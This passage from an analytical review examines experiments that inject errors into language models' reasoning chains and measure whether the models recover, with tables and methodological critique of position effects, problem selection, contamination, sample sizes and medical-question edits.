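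How much harm a last-step error does also depends on the measure. Such an error is the most harmful kind when the final answer is scored, but *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measures propagation as damage to later steps, so a last-step error counts as harmless by construction. In four-step tasks, six of the seven errors by Llama 3.3 70B fell on the last step, and the model seemed immune to propagation. In six-step tasks, where more steps followed its errors, a loss appeared.

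### Two sets of results in one paper

In the appendix to the later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues give different figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

| Edit | Drop in the main results (points) | Drop in the appendix (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric slip, step 2 | 14.64 | 59.92 |
| Numeric slip, step 3 | 29.56 | 60.47 |
| Numeric slip, step 4 | 51.69 | 61.70 |
| Operator swap, step 2 of 2 | 43.97 | 69.67 |
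| Operator swap, step 4 of 4 | Not given | 80.80 |

The appendix describes the numeric drops as "relatively uniform across positions", and they differ by less than two points. On these figures, there is almost no late-stage fragility for numeric slips. It remains only for operator swaps, where the comparison is between problems of different lengths, with the error in the last step of each.

Measuring the drops relative to ordinary accuracy, instead of in percentage points, does not reconcile the figures. A fall from 95.75 to 81.11 percent is a relative drop of about 15 percent, far below 60 percent.

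The appendix figures may be left over from an earlier experiment. The appendix refers readers to Section 4.3 for the injection results, but those results are in Section 4.3 only in the earlier version of the paper. In the later version they are in Section 5.3. A leftover would explain why the paper has two sets of results, but not why they differ so much or which is right. The steep rise for numeric slips is uncertain until Zhang and colleagues publish their code or clarify the figures.

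The choice also affects their correction system, because they fitted its position weights to the injection results. With the main figures, an error at step 4 is 3.5 times as harmful as one at step 2 (51.69 ÷ 14.64). With the appendix figures, it is only 1.03 times as harmful, which leaves almost no reason to give late steps more weight.

A smaller problem is the baseline. The main results use 95.75 percent, which is the model's accuracy on all four-step problems (1,936 correct out of 2,022). But Zhang and colleagues say they injected errors into chains validated as correct, so the original accuracy on those was 100 percent. Measured from 100, the three numeric drops would each be 4.25 points larger, at 18.89, 33.81 and 55.94 points, which leaves the order of the positions unchanged.

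A separate clean-prefix control for each position would be a better baseline. A model that continues from an unedited step 2 still has two steps where it can go wrong, while one that continues from step 4 has none. Control accuracy should therefore be a little higher for late positions, and using separate controls would make the measured gap slightly larger.

The number of chains behind each result is also unclear. Assuming the model wrote one continuation per chain, no whole number of chains out of either 2,022 or 1,936 rounds to 66.19 percent. The results for step 2 of 2 and step 3 of 3 don't match their totals either. Zhang and colleagues probably used a subset of the chains for these results, perhaps because some steps had no suitable number or operator to change. If so, the results for early and late steps may come from partly different problems, even within chains of the same length.

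### Why Jia and Mu found the opposite

The table combines all of Jia and Mu's edits to Gemma-2-9B's chains on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and gives the results by position.

| Position of the edit | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.2 | 29.3 | 33.5 |
| 50% | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| 75% | 53.9 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

Later errors propagated less, and the model mostly bypassed them instead of correcting them. This is plausibly because a late error follows much correct reasoning, which may already have determined the answer. The 7,691 chains produced 21,238 continuations, nearly three each, so most chains were probably edited once at each position. If so, differences between problems cannot explain much of the decline in propagation.

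Propagation also rose with the number of steps left after the edit, from 19.7 percent with one or two steps to 41.0 percent with nine or more. The lowest category starts at one step, which implies that Jia and Mu never edited the last step, unless they counted the edited step as one of the steps left. They do not state a rule against editing the last step.

The effect of remaining steps is harder to interpret than the effect of position, because comparing edits by remaining steps also means comparing long chains with short ones, and some tasks produce longer chains than others. Among edits with three or four steps remaining, propagation was 29.4 percent at the early position, 23.1 percent at the middle and 30.6 percent at the late one. The late edits in this group must come from the longest chains, since a chain with three or four steps left after the three-quarter mark has about 12 to 16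 steps in total, while one with the same number left after the first quarter has only four or five. This conflicts with Jia and Mu's explanation, which attributes the late rise to hard tasks with short chains.

The evidence better supports the other part of their explanation, that the mix of tasks matters. The propagation rate for late edits in this group was 38.1 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 25.9 percent on MMLU and 4.8 percent on GSM8K, so the combined rate depends heavily on how many continuations come from each test.

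The position results are also limited evidence about arithmetic, because only about a tenth of the continuations came from GSM8K. All the others followed text edits, not changed numbers or operators. The decline from 33.5 to 22.5 percent therefore mainly reflects how Gemma responds to false claims in exam and logic questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied how Qwen responds to wrong numbers and operators in school arithmetic.

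### What remains when the last step is excluded

The three largest drops in Zhang and colleagues' main results all occur at the last step. Excluding that step removes most of the apparent contradiction and leaves only three results, which are drops of 14.64 points at step 2 of 4, 29.56 points at step 3 of 4, and 17.91 points at step 2 of 3. Only the first two can be used to compare positions within chains of equal length.

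That gap of about 15 points still contradicts Jia and Mu. Steps 2 and 3 of a four-step chain lie at the 50 and 75 percent marks, both of which they tested. Between those positions, propagation fell from 27.4 to 22.5 percent in their study, while the share of wrong answers rose from 18.9 to 33.8 percent in the other. The last step can fully explain the disagreement only if many of the four-step chains end by repeating the result, so that step 3 already contains the answer.

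Commitment could explain the gap, but so could the number of chances to repair the error. Let F(r) be the share of wrong answers when r steps remain after the edit, and suppose that a fixed share s of the failures survives each further step. Then

F(r) = F(0) · sʳ.

With s = 0.58, this gives almost exactly the observed rates.

| Steps remaining | Wrong answers observed (%) | Wrong answers predicted (%) |
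|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9 | 55.9 (used to fit) |
| 1 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 18.8 |

Each additional step would then prevent about two fifths of the remaining failures, and the model would be no more committed at step 4 than at step 2. Three data points are too few to establish this formula, but they show that the results can be explained without assuming that commitment grows.

Another possible explanation is that early steps often restate quantities from the question, as the first step of Natalia's solution does with the 48 clips. An edit there is more likely to be a copying error. In experiments by Yee and colleagues, GPT-4 repaired copying errors more easily than calculation errors. The late errors that Zhang and colleagues injected may therefore have been harder for reasons other than their position.

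*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of computing and memory faults unrelated to the paper by Zhang and colleagues, also suggests that an effect of content can look like an effect of position. Models were less likely to recover from faults early in the text than from later ones. But when the researchers tested every fourth token of one GSM8K problem, with 100 faults at each position tested, accuracy stayed near 100 percent at most positions and fell by up to 10 percent at two. They think such critical points are often numbers used in the calculation. These faults disturb the model's computation instead of inserting a readable mistake, so the result is only an analogy.

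The type of task may explain why additional steps after an error help in one study and hurt in the other. In a word problem where every step uses the previous result, a wrong value will reach the answer unless the model corrects it. More steps cannot make the answer more wrong, but they give the model more chances to recover the correct value. In an exam question, a false claim may be only one of several considerations. Later steps can build on the claim if it comes early, but if it comes late, the earlier reasoning may already favor the right option. Neither study tested this explanation.

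### An experiment that would decide between the explanations

In a chain of fixed length, moving the error one step later adds a step before it and removes one after it. Editing different steps of the same chain therefore cannot separate the effect of commitment from the effect of having more or fewer chances to repair the error. An experimenter has to vary the two independently, and can do so by keeping a calculation fixed and changing the problem around it.

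The cookie problem can be changed so that the same error comes earlier or later. If Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 12 × 8 = 96 is the second step. If she bakes eight dozen, it is the first. It is also the last step if the problem ends with the total number of cookies. If 16 people then share them, one more step follows, and further steps can be added in the same way. The injected error is always 80 instead of 96, so its size and kind stay constant.

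The experimenter would also vary whether the prefix states the answer, because the explanations predict different results. When the edited calculation is the last one, half of the prefixes would stop right after it, and the rest would include a sentence giving 80 as the final answer.

| Change | If the model becomes committed | If extra steps allow repair | If a stated answer closes the problem |
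|---|---|---|---|
| More correct steps before the error | More wrong answers | No change | No change |
| More steps after the error | No change | Fewer wrong answers | No change |
| Wrong answer stated at the end of the prefix | Little change | Little change | Many more wrong answers |

More than one explanation could be correct, and the design would measure how much each contributes. If adding steps after the error led to more wrong answers, that would support the cascading hypothesis.

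A further condition would test directly whether models fail to correct late errors mainly because they do not return to a problem once an answer has been stated. The experimenter would add a neutral sentence such as "Let me go through this again" after the error, both in the middle of chains and after a stated answer. If this explanation is right, the sentence should help much more after a stated answer than in the middle of a chain.

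Each version needs its own clean-prefix control, including one with the neutral sentence. About 300 problems per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 20 to 30 percent. Running the same design on exam questions, with false claims in place of wrong numbers, would show whether the type of task reverses the effect of additional steps.

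## Which problems and models the results speak for

Injecting an error into a correct chain of reasoning requires a correct chain to start from, so these experiments exclude problems that the model always fails. The model makes many of its natural errors on those problems. A recovery rate can therefore be accurate for the problems tested but a poor guide to how often the model recovers from its own errors in ordinary use.

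### Problems that drop out

Jia and Mu gave Gemma-2-9B 11,390 questions and kept the 7,691 that it answered correctly in at least three steps. This filter removed 13.5 percent of the questions from GSM8K, 25.2 percent from MMLU and 42.1 percent from BIG-Bench Hard. They acknowledge the imbalance but argue that it does not undermine their finding that errors propagate more on harder tasks, because the filter biases every difficulty level in the same direction.

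The size of the bias can differ between tasks. The filter discards more questions from the hard tasks and keeps their easier ones, so those tasks probably look more robust than they are. If so, propagation rises more steeply with difficulty than measured. The finding that it rises still holds, but the measured propagation rates are likely to be too low.

Von Recum and colleagues filtered more strictly. They started with 2,360 competition problems whose answers a program could check and kept 600 that all nine of their models had solved. (A limit on how many problems could share the same answer also removed some.) The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter models were tested only on problems that a model about one twentieth their size could solve. Near-perfect recovery on such problems does not show how the larger models handle errors on problems at the limit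 of their ability.

Researchers who test people select problems the same way. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses 27 problems on which every chain was correct and injects errors into chains for nine of them, which gives 42 faulty chains. The stated reason for injecting errors is that natural ones are hard to control when the same reasoning has to appear in several formats.

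Misra and colleagues instead studied the chains that this selection discards, collecting 601 with wrong answers. They sorted the errors into six kinds, which covered 93.5 percent of the chains, and observed that early errors typically carried through to the end. But their sample leaves out chains that recover from an early error and reach the right answer, so it cannot show how often early errors carry through.

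### A worked example, and how to reweight it

An invented example shows how far recovery rates from injected and natural errors can differ. Suppose 90 percent of problems are easy for a model and 10 percent are hard. On the easy problems, it makes an error 1 percent of the time and recovers from 90 percent of errors. On the hard ones, it makes an error 40 percent of the time and recovers from only 30 percent. Assume also that no chain contains more than one natural error, and that injected and natural errors on the same kind of problem are equally easy to repair.

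| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chains without a natural error | 891 | 60 | 951 |
| Recoveries if each of these chains gets one injected error | 801.9 | 18 | 819.9 |
| Natural errors | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Recoveries from natural errors | 8.1 | 12 | 20.1 |

The experimenter measures a recovery rate of 86 percent (819.9 / 951), but the model recovers from only 41 percent (20.1 / 49) of its natural errors.

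The filter causes little of this gap. If the experimenter could inject an error into all 1,000 problems, the rate would still be 84 percent. Most of the gap arises because the experimenter injects one error into each problem, while the model makes 40 of its 49 errors on the hard problems.

The experimenter can correct for this by weighting each group by its number of natural errors. Let n_d be the number of problems in group d, e_d the share of them on which the model makes an error, and R_d the recovery rate for injected errors. The estimate for natural errors is then

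R = Σ n_d · e_d · R_d / Σ n_d · e_d.

In the example, easy problems get a weight of 9/49 and hard ones 40/49, which gives the correct 41 percent. To form the groups, an experimenter could run the model 20 times on every problem and sort the problems by how often it fails.

Using wrong answers as the weights leaves out the errors from which the model recovered, although wrong answers are easier to count than errors. In the example, there are 0.9 wrong answers on easy problems and 28 on hard ones. Weighting by these gives a recovery rate of 32 percent, which is too low. Dividing the wrong answers in each group by 1 − R_d gives the number of errors (0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and 28 / 0.7 = 40).

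The correction can be small. For operator swaps in the last step, Zhang and colleagues report recovery rates of 54.88 percent in two-step chains and 39.41 percent in three-step chains. The average is 44 percent when weighted by the number of correct chains and 41 percent when weighted by estimated natural errors. However, these two groups contain only 90 of the model's 377 wrong answers, and there is no recovery rate for the longest solutions.

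Reweighting also can't correct for differences between injected errors and the model's own errors within a problem. It assumes that a model repairs both equally often on the same kind of problem, and the results of Wu and colleagues contradict this. If the model in the example recovered from only 10 percent of its own errors on hard problems, its true overall recovery rate would be 25 percent, but the reweighted estimate would still be 41 percent.

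Problems that the model never solves are also hard to include, because the model writes no correct chain for them. An experimenter can take one from a stronger model or from the solutions supplied with the test, as Aravindan and Kejriwal did. The experiment can then cover the hardest problems, but the model has to continue text that it could not have written. A chain from another source also cannot reproduce a failure that begins with misreading the question, because its correct first steps already rule out the misreading.

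### Questions the model may have seen before

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly injected their errors into GSM8K's training problems, which the dataset's creators published with solutions for training models. The problem counts they give for Qwen2.5-7B add up to 7,473. The training set has about 7,470 problems according to *DCR* (2025), a study of test questions leaking into training data, while the test set has 1,319 according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026).

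Developers do train models on GSM8K's training problems. OpenAI, for example, stated in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had mixed part of the GSM8K training set into GPT-4's training data. It is less certain whether Qwen2.5-7B learned from these exact problems. It solved 95.0 percent of the 7,473 training problems, compared with 91.4 percent in the main GSM8K comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The higher score would be expected if the model had seen the training problems before, but a different prompt or scoring method could also explain it.

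*DCR* gives Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 36.1 percent on GSM8K. The model solved only 59.5 percent of the problems in that study, so the test conditions must have differed from those of Zhang and colleagues.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures the share of GSM8K questions on which four other small models show a statistical sign of memorization. The share ranged from 21.2 percent for Gemma-2-2B to 78.1 percent for Falcon3-3B. It fell to zero for all four models in a control that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators, which changed the solutions. The experimenters conclude that the models had memorized some of the original text.

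A model that remembers a solution can write the correct value after an injected error without redoing the calculation. In the output, this would look like a silent bypass. Gemma-2-9B silently bypassed most of the errors that Jia and Mu injected on GSM8K. They attribute these bypasses to arithmetic shortcuts, but their experiment does not rule out memory. If memory contributes, recovery on new problems will be lower than the published rates.

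Familiarity with the problems is less of a threat to Zhang and colleagues' claim about late errors. A model that remembers the answer should be better at rejecting a wrong last step, yet errors in that step did the most harm in their main results. Familiarity affects how often the model recovers overall more than it affects the comparison between positions, unless the model remembers some steps better than others.

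*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* deliberately trained models on 660 of the GSM8K test questions and kept the other 659 out of training. Injecting the same kinds of error into both halves and comparing the recovery rates could directly measure how training on a problem affects recovery. Using new problems would be simpler, but rewording old ones is not enough, because a model may still recognize the numbers and recall the answer.

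### How much 100 problems can show

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested each kind of edit on 100 problems. GPT 5.2's score dropped 7 points after wrong arithmetic, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce (p is 0.02 or 0.04, depending on whether the model solved, with the error, the one problem it had failed without it). But the size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points. They would need roughly 625 problems to estimate it to within 2 points either way.

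The sample is also too small to rank the stronger models. Qwen3 235B lost 3 points, and its 4-point difference from GPT 5.2 could easily be due to chance. The paper's significance marks don't settle such questions. The paper marks a 4-point drop for GPT-4o-mini after irrelevant remarks as significant, but not the 35-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B after wrong arithmetic, which is far too large to be due to chance. The marks evidently don't come from a test of whether each model's accuracy fell.

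*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* also relies on 100 problems. Sampling more continuations from the same problems helps only up to a point, because it does not show how recovery varies between problems. Von Recum and colleagues generated about 1.5 million continuations in mathematics, but from only 600 problems. If a model is robust on 90 percent of those, the margin of error when generalizing to similar problems is still about 2.4 percentage points.

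### One error or several

Most of these experiments put a single error into each chain. Jia and Mu note that several consistent errors might propagate more often, but leave testing this to later work. Von Recum and colleagues tested repeated errors on their 326 logic problems. They inserted up to five wrong steps, starting 30 percent of the way through the chain, and let the model write a paragraph between insertions.

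| Model | Correct after 1 wrong step (%) | After 2 (%) | After 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 52.0 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 90.5 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 98.1 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

Additional errors did less harm than they would have if each had independently carried the same risk. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 84.9 percent of the time after five wrong steps, compared with the 74 percent (0.942⁵) expected under that assumption. The failures may be concentrated in a few problems that the models already get wrong after one error. The models may also be more likely to look for errors after finding one.

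These were separate mistakes, each of which the model could reject in the next paragraph. A natural error often spreads, so that several later steps contain the same wrong value. In the experiments by Yee and colleagues, GPT-4 recovered far less often after a single repetition of a wrong value. A model that resists five unrelated errors may therefore still fail to recover from one that has spread.

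### Small open models and frontier models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Zhang and colleagues injected errors only into the reasoning chains of Qwen2.5-7B. Jia and Mu tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and say a full run on models with 70 billion or more exceeded their computing budget. Aravindan and Kejriwal cover the widest range.

| Model | Correct partial solution (%) | With wrong arithmetic (%) |
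|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98 | 92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. A result from a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters does not carry over to the strongest models of 2025, which more capable models have since replaced.

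However, the results may overstate how well the strong models recover from errors, for two reasons. School arithmetic is easy for them, so they can redo the calculation. They also received the faulty text as a partial solution to complete, and Gemini 3 Flash's output refers to it as supplied from outside. If they correct such text more readily than their own, as many models did in *Self-Correction Bench*, the test overstates how well they correct themselves.

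A harder test for frontier models uses tasks on which they still make natural errors, such as long, multi-step tasks carried out by an AI agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models could find the step where such a run went wrong. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9 percent of cases and came within three steps in 48.7 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.8 and 45.8 percent. Two large open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the exact step in under 20 percent of cases.

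The models were better at judging whether a run contained an error at all. The best F1 scores were 69.9 percent on software engineering, 80.0 on science and 88.2 on computer use. F1 here combines the share of faulty runs that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The software engineering score may not mean much, because a model that flagged every run would score 67 percent if half the runs were faulty.

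Finding errors on request differs from recovering from them, but these results still show that near-perfect recovery on GSM8K does not mean a model can reliably find errors in general. To learn how today's strongest models recover, researchers would have to run the injection experiment on problems those models sometimes get wrong.

### A changed number in medical reasoning

Two studies from 2026 apply similar edits to medicine, where few steps are calculations. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They altered the models' reasoning chains in seven ways, including deleting a step, reordering steps, inserting a neutral sentence and changing a number. They then let the model continue from the altered chain.

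On average over five of these edits, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the chains are largely decorative, meaning they do not drive the answer. In a separate comparison, asking nine open models for a chain did not raise their accuracy.

Accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, though. Xu and colleagues included incorrect chains as well as correct ones, so an edit could correct a wrong answer as well as spoil a right one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled, even though between 11 and 26 percent of its answers changed, depending on the edit.

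The comparison with a neutral sentence is more informative about numeric slips.

| Model | Answers changed by an altered number (%) | By a neutral sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 41 | 40 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 21 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 3 |

Of the nine models with published figures, only Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer much more often after an altered number. For the other eight, the two rates differ by at most two points, so their answers probably changed because the text was edited at all rather than because the number was wrong.

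But the numeric edit was a weak test. The program picked a number in the chain at random and shifted it by −3, −1, 1, 2 or 7. Many chains label their steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the program could pick those numbers too. In the printed chain about a drug for mountain sickness, the only visible numbers are step labels. The program also left the text after the changed number in place. That chain goes on to call acetazolamide the correct answer, so even a model that relied entirely on the chain would give the same answer.

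A model that remembers the answer to a question can give it regardless of what the chain contains. Editing the chain rather than the question therefore does not rule out memorized questions as an alternative explanation, although Xu and colleagues argue that it does. Their own check suggests that something like memorization may matter. When they shuffled the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3 to 38.5 percent, so its answers depended heavily on the order.

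They also edited the questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic", negating a symptom or changing the patient's age. In 72.9 percent of cases, the new chain did not mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually defensible, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never both judged that the correct answer had clearly changed. But these edits test whether a model reads the question, not whether it recovers from an error in its reasoning.

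*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* describes a much larger numeric edit, which multiplies values by a random factor between 2 and 10. This edit and the removal of key steps lowered the study's quality score by only 4 to 7 percent, far less than irrelevant or replaced steps did. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, scored the altered chains without any model continuing them.

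The small drop may therefore reflect how the score works. Coherence has the largest positive weight, so a chain with steps from another question loses points almost by design, while a wrong number in a fluent sentence may lower the score only slightly. Three geriatricians rated ordinary chains from the study, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score. They did not rate chains with injected errors, so their ratings do not show that a clinician would consider a tenfold error minor.

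In medicine, the kind of mistake a changed number represents depends on what the number is used for. Changing a step label doesn't correspond to any medical mistake. A changed laboratory value could represent a misread test result, but a small change matters only if it crosses a threshold. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes from a fasting blood sugar of 126 mg/dL or more, so changing 150 to 147 does not affect the diagnosis, while changing 127 to 124 can reverse it. A tenfold change in a drug dose could represent a misplaced decimal point.

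None of these edits imitates a model that overlooks a symptom or draws the wrong conclusion from a correct finding. An experimenter could create the medical counterpart of a wrong intermediate result by changing a conclusion the diagnosis depends on, for instance from "this result rules out an infection" to "this result confirms an infection". The experimenter would have to cut the chain off there so that the model writes the rest itself. A clinician would also need to confirm that reasoning from the altered conclusion leads to a different answer.
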